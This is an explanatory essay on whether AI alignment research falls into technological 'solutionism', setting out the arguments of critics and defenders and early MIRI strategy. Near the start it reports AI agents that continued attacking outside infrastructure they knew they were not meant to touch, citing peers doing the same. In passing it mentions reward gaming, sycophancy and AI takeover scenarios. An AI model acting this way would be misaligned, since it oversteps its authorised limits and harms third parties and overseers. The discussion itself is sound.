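# Do AI Alignment Researchers Treat AI Risk as a Purely Technical Problem?

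## What the solutionism charge says and who makes it

AI alignment is the effort to make an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers or users intend or, more ambitiously, what is good for people. These goals can conflict, since a system that helps a fraudster does what its user intends but harms other people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Gerrit Großmann, 2026) traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

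Researchers have increasingly treated AI alignment as a practical engineering problem. Some collect people's preferences between a model's answers and train the model towards the preferred ones, or write down principles and use those to generate the training feedback. Others study a model's internal workings, known as interpretability research, or build tests and monitors to catch misbehaviour. All of this work on the models themselves is called technical alignment research.

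Much of the field is motivated by a fear of losing control of AI. In the feared scenario, somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do anything a person can. The system keeps improving itself without human input until it far exceeds people, and it then destroys humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect of some other project. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took this prospect seriously early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their philosophical worry into a technical agenda of five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising work that people cannot easily check, letting a system explore without doing damage, and keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those of its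 training.

Small versions of the failure already occur. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. AI agents recognised that nobody intended them to attack outside infrastructure, but they carried on. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Opinions on how far such problems threaten humanity now vary more widely. For most of the 2010s, many people working with AI thought they might have to solve alignment on the first try or face extinction. Some researchers now believe most of the work on alignment is done, a view that Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported and disputed in 2026.

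The AI safety community includes alignment researchers and everyone else working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including people who draft laws, advise governments or campaign. Critics often use "alignment" and "AI safety" interchangeably, so it helps to check which group a given critic means.

What the critics allege is solutionism, the habit of treating a social or political problem as one that technology can solve.

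### From Silicon Valley to the courtroom

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the word "solutionism" in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, an excerpt of which appeared in Policy Options. He found the word in writing on architecture and urban planning, where it referred to grand and narrow answers to complicated, contentious problems. He used it to criticize Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, who he thought recast social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions".

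Morozov objected to how technologists define problems, not only to their habit of applying a favorite tool to all of them. He thought some of the things they wanted to eliminate, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, were actually valuable. In other cases, he thought the problem was real but the fix solved an easier one instead. For example, online courses that have students grade one another's work may deliver facts cheaply, but he believed education means learning to think critically. He also argued that administrators who buy such courses to save money will be less interested in reforming education itself. He still accepted that some problems, such as climate change and obesity, demand urgent action.

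In an interview that year with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, Morozov extended the point to people who wanted to make technology ethical. He complained that lawyers and philosophers discuss how to build an ethical algorithm without asking where anyone should build one at all. Schüll, in turn, criticized him for mocking the Quantified Self movement, whose members track their own sleep, diet and moods, based on its manifestos and media coverage. She had spent time with the members and found them full of the self-doubt he said they lacked. He conceded that judging them by their manifestos might be unfair. Anyone who attributes a habit of mind to a whole community risks the same unfairness.

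The version of the solutionism charge that critics now bring against AI safety comes from a paper on fair machine learning, a research field that tries to build algorithms whose decisions are fair. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps", including the solutionism trap, which is the failure to recognise "that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology". The paper calls this a trap because a careful designer who starts with a model may well improve it by taking in more and more of the social setting, but will never reach the point of asking "whether the technology should be built in the first place".

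Their running example is the risk-assessment tool that American courts use before trial. It predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, and a judge sees the score before releasing the defendant, setting bail or ordering detention. A developer can tune such a tool so that, at given thresholds, racial disparity in the scores stays below some figure. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and if they depart from them more readily for one group than for another, the guarantee may not limit disparity in the judges' orders. The developer could respond by modelling the judge too, and then the police and the prosecutors, without asking whether the court should use a tool at all.

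Selbst and colleagues would ask that question first. If a jurisdiction wants to detain fewer people before trial, they would have researchers compare the proposed tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with non-violent crimes. Sometimes the right decision is not to build the tool. Where the law requires one, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, they would build it and address the remaining traps. They identified two situations in which starting from technology is likely to go wrong, however well the designers do their work. In the first, people are still fighting over what the goal means, so the code fixes a definition that continues to change politically. In the second, the social system is too complex for anyone to model.

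The other four traps are framing (modelling too little of the system that produces the outcome), portability (using a tool in a social setting it wasn't designed for), formalism (treating a mathematical formula as the whole meaning of a contested idea such as fairness) and the ripple effect (overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it).

Selbst and colleagues directed the accusation at their own field, including themselves. They called most of the field's individual papers excellent on their own terms but objected to its general method.

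Applying this argument to AI safety takes some care because the technology plays a different role. A risk score is a proposed remedy for an existing injustice, and a court can reject it and try something else. Advanced AI is the source of the danger that alignment researchers want to reduce, and their methods are meant to fix systems that companies are already building. When critics ask whether anyone should build "this", they could mean the AI system or the alignment method, and they do not always say which.

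### The charge reaches AI safety

The solutionism charge became prominent in 2023, as governments began to spend money on AI safety. The United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models and was planning an international summit. In *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, objected to the research programme that stood to benefit. Their article, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions". They wrote that only a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system, could truly limit the present and potential dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust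 and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

The charge here is that a research agenda leaves too much out, and it came as funders were settling their priorities. Lazar did not want technical researchers to stop their work. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting he co-organised that November, which brought AI safety researchers together with scholars of fairness, accountability and transparency.

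In the same months, *A shrinking path to safety* (Vallor and Luger, 2023) criticized a different target, the British government, whose taskforce had announced that it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". The two Edinburgh professors drew on the history of safety engineering. Car designers who tested seatbelts on dummies shaped like the average man produced vehicles that kill women at far higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, failed to ensure accuracy on darker skin, and during the pandemic the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. Vallor and Luger agreed that the state needed technical expertise but argued that it was mistaking one part of safety for the whole.

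*What is AI alignment*, a July 2023 essay in The Conversation, criticized Silicon Valley and OpenAI's "superalignment" plan to use a roughly human-level AI to help align a far more capable one. Its central complaint was that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and whose values count, when that decision should be made through public debate and democratic institutions.

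Morozov had returned to the subject in June, a month after more than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In an essay for *The New York Times*, which DT Next reprinted as *The true threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he attacked "AGI-ism", his name for the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once someone makes it safe, good for everyone. He argued that its real risks were political and "won't be fixed by taming rebellious robots". He expected AGI to entrench private firms in public services, much as Uber had courted cities with subsidised fares, then raised fares when investors wanted their money back. He directed the charge at a lobby of academics, investors and entrepreneurs led by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Alignment researchers belong in that group only if they share its enthusiasm for AGI.

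In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a narrower and more technical argument. They challenged the assumption that inspecting a model can show whether it is safe, which they considered so common that people rarely state it. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, can read like any ordinary email, perhaps a reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be certain that a model would never write a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it writing emails altogether. Disinformation is similar, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. In both cases the model does nothing its developers forbade, so better alignment would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor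 wanted the main defences placed elsewhere, for instance in email scanners.

They blamed companies that invest in testing models before release, researchers who patch the weaknesses of alignment methods, some safety advocates who want to restrict openly available models, and policymakers looking for a threshold of computing power at which to intervene. Their essay is mainly about misuse by people. They thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and to systems that game their rewards, which are closer to what alignment researchers fear, and they did not call aligning models useless. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepted a number of their points but objected to the blanket rule, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

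Unlike these critics, Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick bases the charge on the trap described by Selbst and colleagues. Pi's short commentary, *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (2025), cites their 2019 paper and lists three symptoms of the trap in the field of AI safety.

One assumption Pi criticizes is that AGI is inevitable. Pi argues that researchers who treat its arrival as settled while working to reduce its risks never ask whether it is desirable or whether the public could stop it. Forecasts of AGI differ too much to show that it is inevitable, and societies have limited research before, including research on nuclear weapons and human embryos. Pi's argument extends the option not to build from the courtroom tool to the AI system itself.

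The next symptom Pi describes is the neglect of power. Companies trying to build AGI also fund safety research and hire independent safety researchers. In Pi's view, this helps make it seem legitimate to ask how to deploy AGI safely, but not whether to develop it. Pi adds that organisations that test models often share funders with the policy institutes that recommend testing, and names Dan Hendrycks, a leading figure in AI safety, who helped draft a California bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) while running a for-profit evaluation company. It is plausible that funders influence research agendas in this way, but their influence is hard to observe from outside, and the commentary gives examples of possible conflicts of interest without identifying any question that a researcher dropped because of one.

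The last symptom is trust in experts to decide. Pi cites the British summit of 2023 and an invitation-only meeting in San Francisco, and contrasts them with the consultations before the French summit, where organisers gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens. This part of the charge has less to do with technology, since a closed meeting of lawyers and diplomats would show the same symptom. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) had already extended the idea in a similar way, describing an "ethical solutionism" whose adherents expect statements of principle to solve problems that technology could not.

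The AI Now Institute has also used the term "solutionism" to criticize people who promote AI as a cure. In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), it used "AI solutionism" for the belief that AGI will solve problems such as climate change, and gave the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its example. It criticizes people who warn of extinction on different grounds, arguing that they have helped the industry they fear by making the technology sound all-powerful.

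Researchers who study the AI safety community, and some who belong to it, have made related criticisms. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found that the community's proposals had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" (quoted in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026). Stephen Casper, a technical researcher in the community, has also criticised the field.

The newest version of the charge, from November 2026, is in some ways the most sweeping. Großmann argues that nobody can define alignment well enough to solve it, that nobody could guarantee it across open-ended conditions, and that it would not suffice anyway, because aligned parts do not add up to an aligned whole. One study he relies on compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The organisations met business goals better but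 scored worse on ethics. Großmann still values alignment research as one form of risk control, but he rejects the idea that researchers can solve alignment once and for all and thereby make further development safe.

His leading example of that picture is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants AI development to stop altogether "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The example is surprising because Pi complains that people in AI safety never ask whether anyone should build AGI, and MIRI has considered that question and, for now, opposes building it. Großmann objects to the word "until" in MIRI's position.

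## Strong and weak versions of the charge, and what would test them

MIRI's "until" could mean that development will be safe once somebody solves alignment, which is how Großmann reads it. It could also mean only that development is not safe before then, which leaves open what else has to go right. The mistake that critics describe is expecting safety to follow automatically from alignment, and someone who merely refuses to go ahead without alignment doesn't make it.

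The accusation of solutionism combines three claims, and one can be true of a researcher when the others are not. The strong version is that alignment researchers believe a technical solution would be enough to make advanced AI safe. The weak version is that their effort, money and plans favour technical work too heavily, whatever they believe. The third claim, which Pi took from the solutionism trap, is that they never consider not building advanced AI. Someone who campaigns for a permanent ban has considered not building it, but may still think that alignment, if anyone could achieve it, would solve the whole problem. An interpretability researcher may think politics matters more than anything her lab does, and still study neural networks because that is what she is good at.

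### Needing alignment and relying on it

The claim that alignment is necessary for a good outcome does not imply that it is sufficient, or vice versa, but people on both sides of this argument treat the two claims as interchangeable.

Defenders of the field can mistake the claim that alignment is insufficient for the claim that it is unnecessary. Michael Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that when he criticized the field for making alignment its goal, readers asked whether he wanted uncontrolled superintelligences running around. He calls the underlying confusion, mistaking control over a superintelligence for safety from it, the "AI control fallacy." He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. If her arms are weak, she should strengthen them, but if she makes arm strength the goal, she will eventually swim worse. Critics make the opposite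 mistake when they hear a researcher call alignment necessary and report that he thinks it is sufficient.

In a comment on a 2025 essay by Casper, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that humanity avoids extinction only if nobody ever builds superintelligence, or if somebody works out adequate safety practices and the relevant parties follow them. He thinks each of these is very hard. His formula also gives all three accusations a precise meaning. The strong version is that researchers think working out the practices is enough. The weak version is that the field works on the practices but neglects whether anyone will follow them. The third accusation is that researchers overlook the option of not building superintelligence.

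The weak version is hard to judge because whether a field spends "too much" on technical work depends partly on how hard alignment is. Suppose somebody builds superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance that adequate safety practices exist by then, and *q* the chance that everyone who matters follows them if they do. The chance of a good outcome is then *p* × *q*. Technical work mostly raises *p*, while laws, inspections and treaties mostly raise *q*. With invented figures of *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, raising *p* by ten percentage points improves the chance of a good outcome by 3 points, while raising *q* by ten improves it by 9. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6, the same increases improve it by 6 points and 1 point. Two people who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore agree on every number in a budget and still disagree about whether it shows solutionism.

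### Casper's essay and the replies to it

Byrnes was answering Casper's March 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. Casper uses "alignment" in the narrow sense of getting AI systems to serve their operators' goals and intentions. He argues that this kind of alignment can be enough for safety only if the people who control the AI are reliably benevolent and responsible, and no catastrophe arises from systemic effects, meaning harm that grows out of interactions among many systems and institutions.

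Casper considers both conditions very uncertain, and he expects the one about benevolence to fail. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either some coalition monopolizes the technology or it spreads. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely because global power structures resist overthrow and transformative technologies have historically spread. Nuclear weapons might have allowed one country to control the world in the 1940s, but none did. Once the technology spreads, some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and an AI that faithfully serves a reckless operator is aligned in his sense.

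His main analogy is also nuclear. Engineers have virtually solved what he calls the technical "nuclear alignment" problem, since the technology reliably produces energy or destroys cities, whichever its users want. Casper is glad that power plant disasters are rare, but people still live under a permanent threat of nuclear war, and the reasons are institutional.

The analogy shows that controlling a technology doesn't necessarily make it safe, but not that anyone is close to controlling advanced AI. A bomb also has no goals that could conflict with its owner's. One commenter complained that Casper had left out the danger the field was founded to tackle, an AGI with a mind and aims of its own. Nuclear engineers mostly solved their control problem, which is why the institutional problem now stands out.

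Casper answers that the technical problem in AI is also further along than people think. He told Byrnes that existing alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough, and that if a catastrophe comes, whoever causes it will probably not have been following the best safety practices of the time. In June 2026 he gave recent examples to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. A version of ChatGPT flattered its users to the point of sometimes encouraging suicide, xAI's Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later undressed people in photographs on request. Casper said researchers knew how to prevent all of this by the end of 2023, but the companies hadn't done it. In the terms used above, he thinks *p* is already high and *q* is the bottleneck. These cases give him some support, but they involve chatbots and image tools whose makers could patch them afterwards. The 2026 hacking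 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face fits his view less well.

Byrnes disputed the essay's premise that people working on technical alignment generally believe solving it would suffice. He asked whom Casper was arguing against. He said that he and Nate Soares of MIRI regularly raise non-technical obstacles, and that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance and competitive races.

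Casper thought that large parts of the AI safety community *act* as if a technical solution were sufficient, including most people who work on interpretability, deception by AI systems, and alignment methods meant to scale to more capable systems. He replied, "It's not my goal to talk about words," and declined to defend a claim about what researchers say.

Byrnes replied that if conduct is the standard, the community's conduct includes MIRI's move out of technical alignment and into governance, and the efforts of funders and career advisers to bring people into policy work. He also argued that if Casper defines the community as the people doing technical work, it is circular to use their technical work as evidence about the community. This second argument seems logically right to me, but a critic can still define a group by its members' jobs and then ask what else those people do, such as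 how they vote, what they sign, what they tell governments and where they give money.

Another technical researcher in the thread broadly agreed with Casper's view of the problem. He worked on technical safety because it was his comparative advantage, but he directed almost all of his donations to making AI governance go well. He thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position. His example and his impression prove little about thousands of people, but his case does show why a job title isn't enough to infer what someone believes.

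By the end of the exchange, Casper had narrowed his claim. He was addressing a specific audience, chiefly the frontier companies and their allies, whose focus on alignment "isn't commensurate with its usefulness", and was not saying that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. This weak version of the charge applies to fewer people than the essay's phrase "the AI safety community" suggests. Byrnes agreed that governance is off track. He wished Casper had written two essays, one arguing that technical alignment is easy and the other that institutions are unprepared, because he would have rejected the first and endorsed the second.

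The best evidence for the strong version in this discussion came from a different defender of alignment work, who found it hard to make sense of a never-ending institutional challenge. He expected most coordination problems to become solvable once people have systems vastly more competent than humans and can control or align them, since being smarter is how one solves such problems. He thought the critical period, in which humanity hands control to some kind of successor, would last a few decades at most, and that most of today's institutional difficulties would then end.

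That comes close to saying that alignment would suffice, though the commenter said that a lot of the handover, but not all of it, would be a technical problem. His argument still has the form that critics attack, because it acknowledges institutional problems but expects a technical achievement to resolve them. Casper replied that views like this can easily justify harmful actions, because they make it seem inevitable or desirable that ordinary institutions lose control to some small regime. The commenter answered that he did not want that. He cared about whether institutions make good decisions and placed no value on preserving the present ones.

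Whether he is right depends on why coordination fails. If two countries race because neither can tell what the other is doing, better intelligence and verification could help a great deal. But if each wants to dominate the other, giving both sides smarter advisers may only speed up the race, because an AI that is aligned in Casper's narrow sense serves its operator's aims, including domination.

### Does the criticism of fairness research carry over?

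Unlike the courts' risk score, which was a proposed remedy, advanced AI is itself the hazard. An engineer who redesigns the cooling system of a reactor that could melt down is not confusing a social problem with a technical one. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes a database its user wanted to keep is faulty, and it is reasonable to try to repair it. Proposing a technical remedy for AI risk is therefore not evidence of solutionism in the way that proposing an app to end poverty might be.

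Parts of the criticism do apply to alignment in the ambitious sense, making AI do what is good for people, because that goal is contested in the way Selbst and colleagues warned about. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that the word "alignment" suggests bringing two well-defined things into line. But people disagree about whether AI should follow their goals, interests, stated preferences or values. Someone also has to combine many people's preferences into a single target, which raises mathematical difficulties. People who have long been disadvantaged sometimes learn to want less than would be good for them, so a system that gives them what they want may serve them badly. Better training methods can't settle these questions, but the questions matter much less to the narrower task of stopping a system from doing things that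 nobody wanted.

Even if the hazard is technical and the remedy works, the remedy protects people only from the systems to which somebody applies it. This is a better reply for critics than the analogy with fairness. Casper summed it up to Shapira by saying that you cannot "make AI safe by making safe AI", and gave image generators as an example.

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which produced far more realistic pictures than any earlier model. The company filtered the training data, screened requests, kept the model on its own servers and banned abusive accounts. Casper, who has studied the trade in sexual deepfakes, has never found a sign that any online community regularly used DALL-E 2 to make them. Stable Diffusion was released that August. It was about as capable, anyone could download it, and its makers had trained it on internet data that included a lot of pornography. Within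 a few years, making a fake nude of a real person had become easy, so the fact that OpenAI had solved the problem for its own product made little difference to the victims.

Nielsen applies the same reasoning to far worse dangers. He imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned system refuses, but militaries, open-source developers and people who simply want an AI without restrictions will build other systems, and they can reuse many of the same techniques. Safeguards may also be removed from existing models. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave much more help with pandemic agents. He expects unrestricted systems to remain easier to build because understanding reality as deeply as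 possible is a simple goal that can be tested against reality, while alignment depends on a social agreement that keeps shifting. For Nielsen, the basic danger is the power that such systems confer, whoever or whatever wields it. In his view, safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, so designing a safe system isn't enough, just as designing a safe match isn't enough to prevent fires.

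Byrnes would accept the argument so far, that alignment is insufficient. Casper and Nielsen go further and argue that alignment work can make things worse. Nielsen's main example is training a model on people's preferences between its answers, a technique that Paul Christiano, a leading figure in AI safety, began developing in the mid-2010s. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success helped set off a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls most alignment research "market-supplied safety" because customers and governments want well-behaved products, so companies will pay for it anyway. He advises people who care about safety to work on something the market doesn't supply, such as governance or a pause. He says many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though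 he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Casper makes the point with the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines could increase the total amount of coal burned because cheaper power led people to use more of it. Similarly, if alignment makes each powerful system less risky, companies may build and deploy more of them. Total risk is roughly the number of deployments multiplied by the risk of each, so if better alignment halves the risk per deployment, total risk rises only if deployments more than double as a result. Casper finds it entirely plausible that AI companies are in that situation. He may be right, but he shows only that it is plausible, and the answer could easily differ between a customer-service chatbot and a system that could take over a data centre.

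In 2025 he said he wasn't against alignment solutions, but by June 2026 he had told Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt research on superalignment, on using AI to automate alignment research, and on scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. He also supports slowing AI development, by treaty if possible and otherwise through taxes, liability and regulation. He still spends about half his time on technical work to make models less capable in dangerous domains, a kind of research he exempts from his objection.

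One good reply comes from Byrnes, who compared alignment to biosafety level 4, the strictest containment standard for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. Some laboratories do risky work under weaker precautions, but nobody concludes that inventing the strict ones was a waste of time. He wants one group of people to develop the containment technology and make it cheap, another to press laboratories to use it, and another to argue against doing the most dangerous experiments at all. On this view, a technical specialist does one share of the work, so a charge of imbalance can apply only to how the work is divided overall.

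Shapira objected that Casper's approach assumes second chances. The companies could fix a flattering chatbot after the complaints came in, but Shapira doubts that anyone will get to retry after losing control of a superintelligence. Casper replied that there is probably more room for error than that, and that a system that did seize power would more likely come from a careless or malicious developer than from the most responsible one. If Casper is right about the developer, the responsible company's alignment research would not have prevented the disaster. But if there are no retries, as Shapira expects, the technical work has to succeed before the first such system runs, and an institution that relies on learning from its mistakes would learn too late.

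Byrnes also put to Nielsen the one scenario in which the strong version looks reasonable, where a single superintelligence, or whoever controls it, ends up dominating the world. With no rival systems, how the future goes would depend very largely on what that one system is trying to do. In that case, Byrnes said, alignment *is* the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a means to safety, and one that the market supplies. But the scenario helps to explain the disagreement, because people who expect one system to win have a reason to treat alignment as nearly sufficient, at least if they mean the ambitious kind, while people who expect many competing systems lack that reason.

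### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Most arguments about solutionism generalize about a group, and the choice of group can decide the verdict. Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype of two opposing camps. The "ethics" camp worries about the harm AI already does and sees its roots as social, while the "alignment" camp worries about extinction and "regards the problems as technical in nature". They describe the stereotype in order to criticize it, and they advise readers in a hurry to skip the description.

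They object that the camps overlap and disagree internally. People disagree about how soon AI will be able to do most paid work, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and how dangerous openly available models are, among other things, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The two supposed camps also both accept the need for strong regulation, support many of the same proposals, and recognize that reducing the risks takes more than one discipline. If that is accurate, it counts against the strong version, because people who thought a technical solution was sufficient would have little reason to want regulation.

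In the stereotype, the Alignment camp thinks the problem is technical but also believes that geopolitics and economic competition partly determine the future, beyond any individual's control. Someone who believes this has noticed the social side of the problem but lost hope of changing it. That attitude could lead them to overlook the option of not building AI just as easily as enthusiasm for technology could, but it calls for a different criticism.

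Bristow and colleagues reject the caricature of the two groups but retain one element of it. In their own account of how the groups differ, they still describe alignment work as oriented towards technical solutions to abstract theoretical problems rather than existing social realities. That description concerns the research agenda, so it is relevant to the weak version of the charge. Their paper draws on published arguments, open letters and social media posts up to September 2024. This evidence can show that the two-camp picture is too simple, but not how many researchers hold each view.

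The boundary problem affects defenders as much as critics. Byrnes asked for an example of someone who holds the strong belief, then suggested Dario Amodei of Anthropic and joked that he would happily "no-true-Scotsman" him out of the AI safety community. Byrnes was mocking himself, since a defender who excludes every counterexample can't be proved wrong. The leaders of AI companies matter because they control far more money than independent researchers do, and Casper says that they mostly frame catastrophic risk in terms of technical alignment. But Amodei's views would not be evidence of what other researchers, such as doctoral students, think.

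A fair test needs to define alignment researchers without assuming how they view AI risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the community built a "parallel universe" for producing knowledge, in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work outside ordinary academic channels. A study could include everyone who has passed through those programmes or taken that funding, whatever they work on now, and then examine what they believe and do. This would miss some company staff who came to alignment from mainstream machine learning, so they need to be counted separately. The answer may differ for founders, independent technical researchers, laboratory staff, executives and people in governance.

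### What would count as evidence

The strong version of the charge is about what researchers believe. The best test is to ask them how likely they think a catastrophe would be if technical alignment worked, with "worked" defined in the question. Anyone who answers "still quite likely" does not hold the strong belief, however much time they spend on interpretability. Asking whether alignment is important, or even essential, would not test this, because researchers can say yes whether or not they hold the belief.

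Testing the weak version means looking at where effort goes and what plans contain, and comparing them with some standard for the right balance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the safety policies of frontier AI companies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and restricting their use, and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. The weak version predicts this kind of imbalance, but rules about when to release a model are institutional measures too, so the gap isn't simply between technology and politics. The paper attributes the gap to incentives, since a company that invests in making the wider world more resilient bears the cost itself while the benefits go to everyone. Companies in that position would underinvest even if none of their employees saw AI risk as purely technical. Evidence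 of imbalance can therefore confirm the weak version without settling whether a habit of mind is to blame.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that researchers *never* consider not building AGI, and MIRI is one. Byrnes is another. He told Casper that never building AGI is an option in principle, but that he doubted it would hold in practice because "forever is a very long time". He may be wrong to give up on the option so quickly, but he did consider it. A more careful critic would say that researchers *rarely* consider it, or that those inside AI companies don't. Testing either claim would take evidence about typical researchers and official plans. The table below sets out what would count for and against each version.

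| Version of the charge | Would support it | Would count against it | Settles little |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong:** researchers believe a technical solution would be enough | Asked to suppose that alignment works, most researchers put the remaining risk of catastrophe near zero; their plans need nothing else to go right | They still expect serious danger from misuse, conflict or concentrated power, and say what else is needed | Job titles; statements that alignment is essential |
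| **Weak:** effort, money and plans favour technical work too heavily | Technical work takes most of the staff and money, and there is good reason to think that more institutional work would reduce risk further | Institutional work already gets a large share, or alignment proves to be the tighter bottleneck | A ratio of staff or money with no view on how hard alignment is; sincere talk about governance |
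| **Option not to build:** researchers never consider leaving the technology undeveloped | Texts, plans and interviews treat the arrival of advanced AI as fixed and give no reason | Researchers call for a halt, or weigh one and reject it for stated reasons | The fact that someone works on alignment; one famous advocate of a halt, if the claim is "rarely" rather than "never" |

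## Early alignment writings and the pivotal act

If the strong version of the charge was ever true of anyone in the field, it was most likely true of Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI, the organisation he co-founded. Byrnes conceded that alignment would be nearly the whole problem if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world. Yudkowsky thought something like that scenario was the most probable one, and from 2008 to 2022 he and his colleagues reasoned about strategy on that basis.

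### Who has to cooperate

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an academic book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted ways of reducing the danger from AI by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so one small group can defeat it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task.

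He thought that unanimous strategies were hopeless and that majoritarian ones sometimes worked but took decades and a good deal of luck. He advised people against trying a majoritarian strategy unless they would devote their lives to it. He considered local strategies usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

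He also argued that the right strategy depends on how powerful a single AI can become, which nobody gets to choose. Without this argument, he could be accused of choosing the problem he found easier to work on. If the first advanced AIs can't do catastrophic damage by themselves, and a majority of safe AIs can protect people from a few dangerous ones, ordinary politics could be enough. Legislatures could require researchers to report how they keep their systems safe and penalise those whose systems cause harm, and a few lawbreakers wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

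In what Yudkowsky called the difficult local scenario, the first AI to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, could wipe out humanity if it were hostile and could stop any hostile AI from appearing if it were friendly. The outcome would depend almost entirely on that first system, so someone would have to get it right on the first try, "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard". Yudkowsky focused his strategy on this scenario. He also described a worse one, in which a single hostile AI could destroy humanity whatever the friendly ones did, and no AI could stop people from building more. Only unanimous restraint would help there, and he thought humanity would be doomed because someone would eventually build a hostile AI.

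He admitted that he had no precise calculation showing that AI would improve in sharp jumps. His fallback argument was that preparing for a jump does little harm if none comes, because the same technical work would help to make most AIs safe, whereas a plan designed for slow progress fails catastrophically if there is a jump. This argument omits the harm of neglecting politics. By his own account, a political movement takes decades to build, so if AI progressed slowly, a field that had spent those decades on the local strategy could have useful techniques but no movement.

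In the chapter, Yudkowsky also considered the option not to build, contrary to the claim that researchers never do. He called not building a hostile AI "excellent advice", but he thought that halting a technology altogether usually requires unanimity, and that even slowing one down requires a majority. He may have given up on the option too quickly.

Six years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014), a philosopher then at Oxford, also thought that one project might gain a decisive lead over all the others, but he came to a more political conclusion. In his chapter on strategy, he treated the race between projects as a danger in its own right. A team that fears being overtaken has a reason to skimp on safety, so the safety of the first system depends partly on how rival teams behave. He argued that collaboration would reduce the hurry, make violent conflict less likely, let teams share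 ideas about how to control their systems, and help to spread the benefits. He proposed a norm that people should develop superintelligence only for the good of all humanity, and suggested that companies could begin by pledging to share any profits above some enormous threshold.

Bostrom didn't expect people to abstain forever. He conjectured that unless technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. But they can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he wanted to delay the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. His book, the best-known early one on the subject, does not say that a technical solution would be enough, though it gives several chapters to controlling a superintelligence and only part of one to collaboration.

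### From one safe AI to a safe world

Yudkowsky's difficult local scenario assumes that a friendly AI can prevent hostile ones. The idea of a pivotal act describes what that AI would have to do. The standard definition comes from *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. It defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people use the term for an action that decisively wins the struggle to survive advanced AI, or makes winning far more likely.

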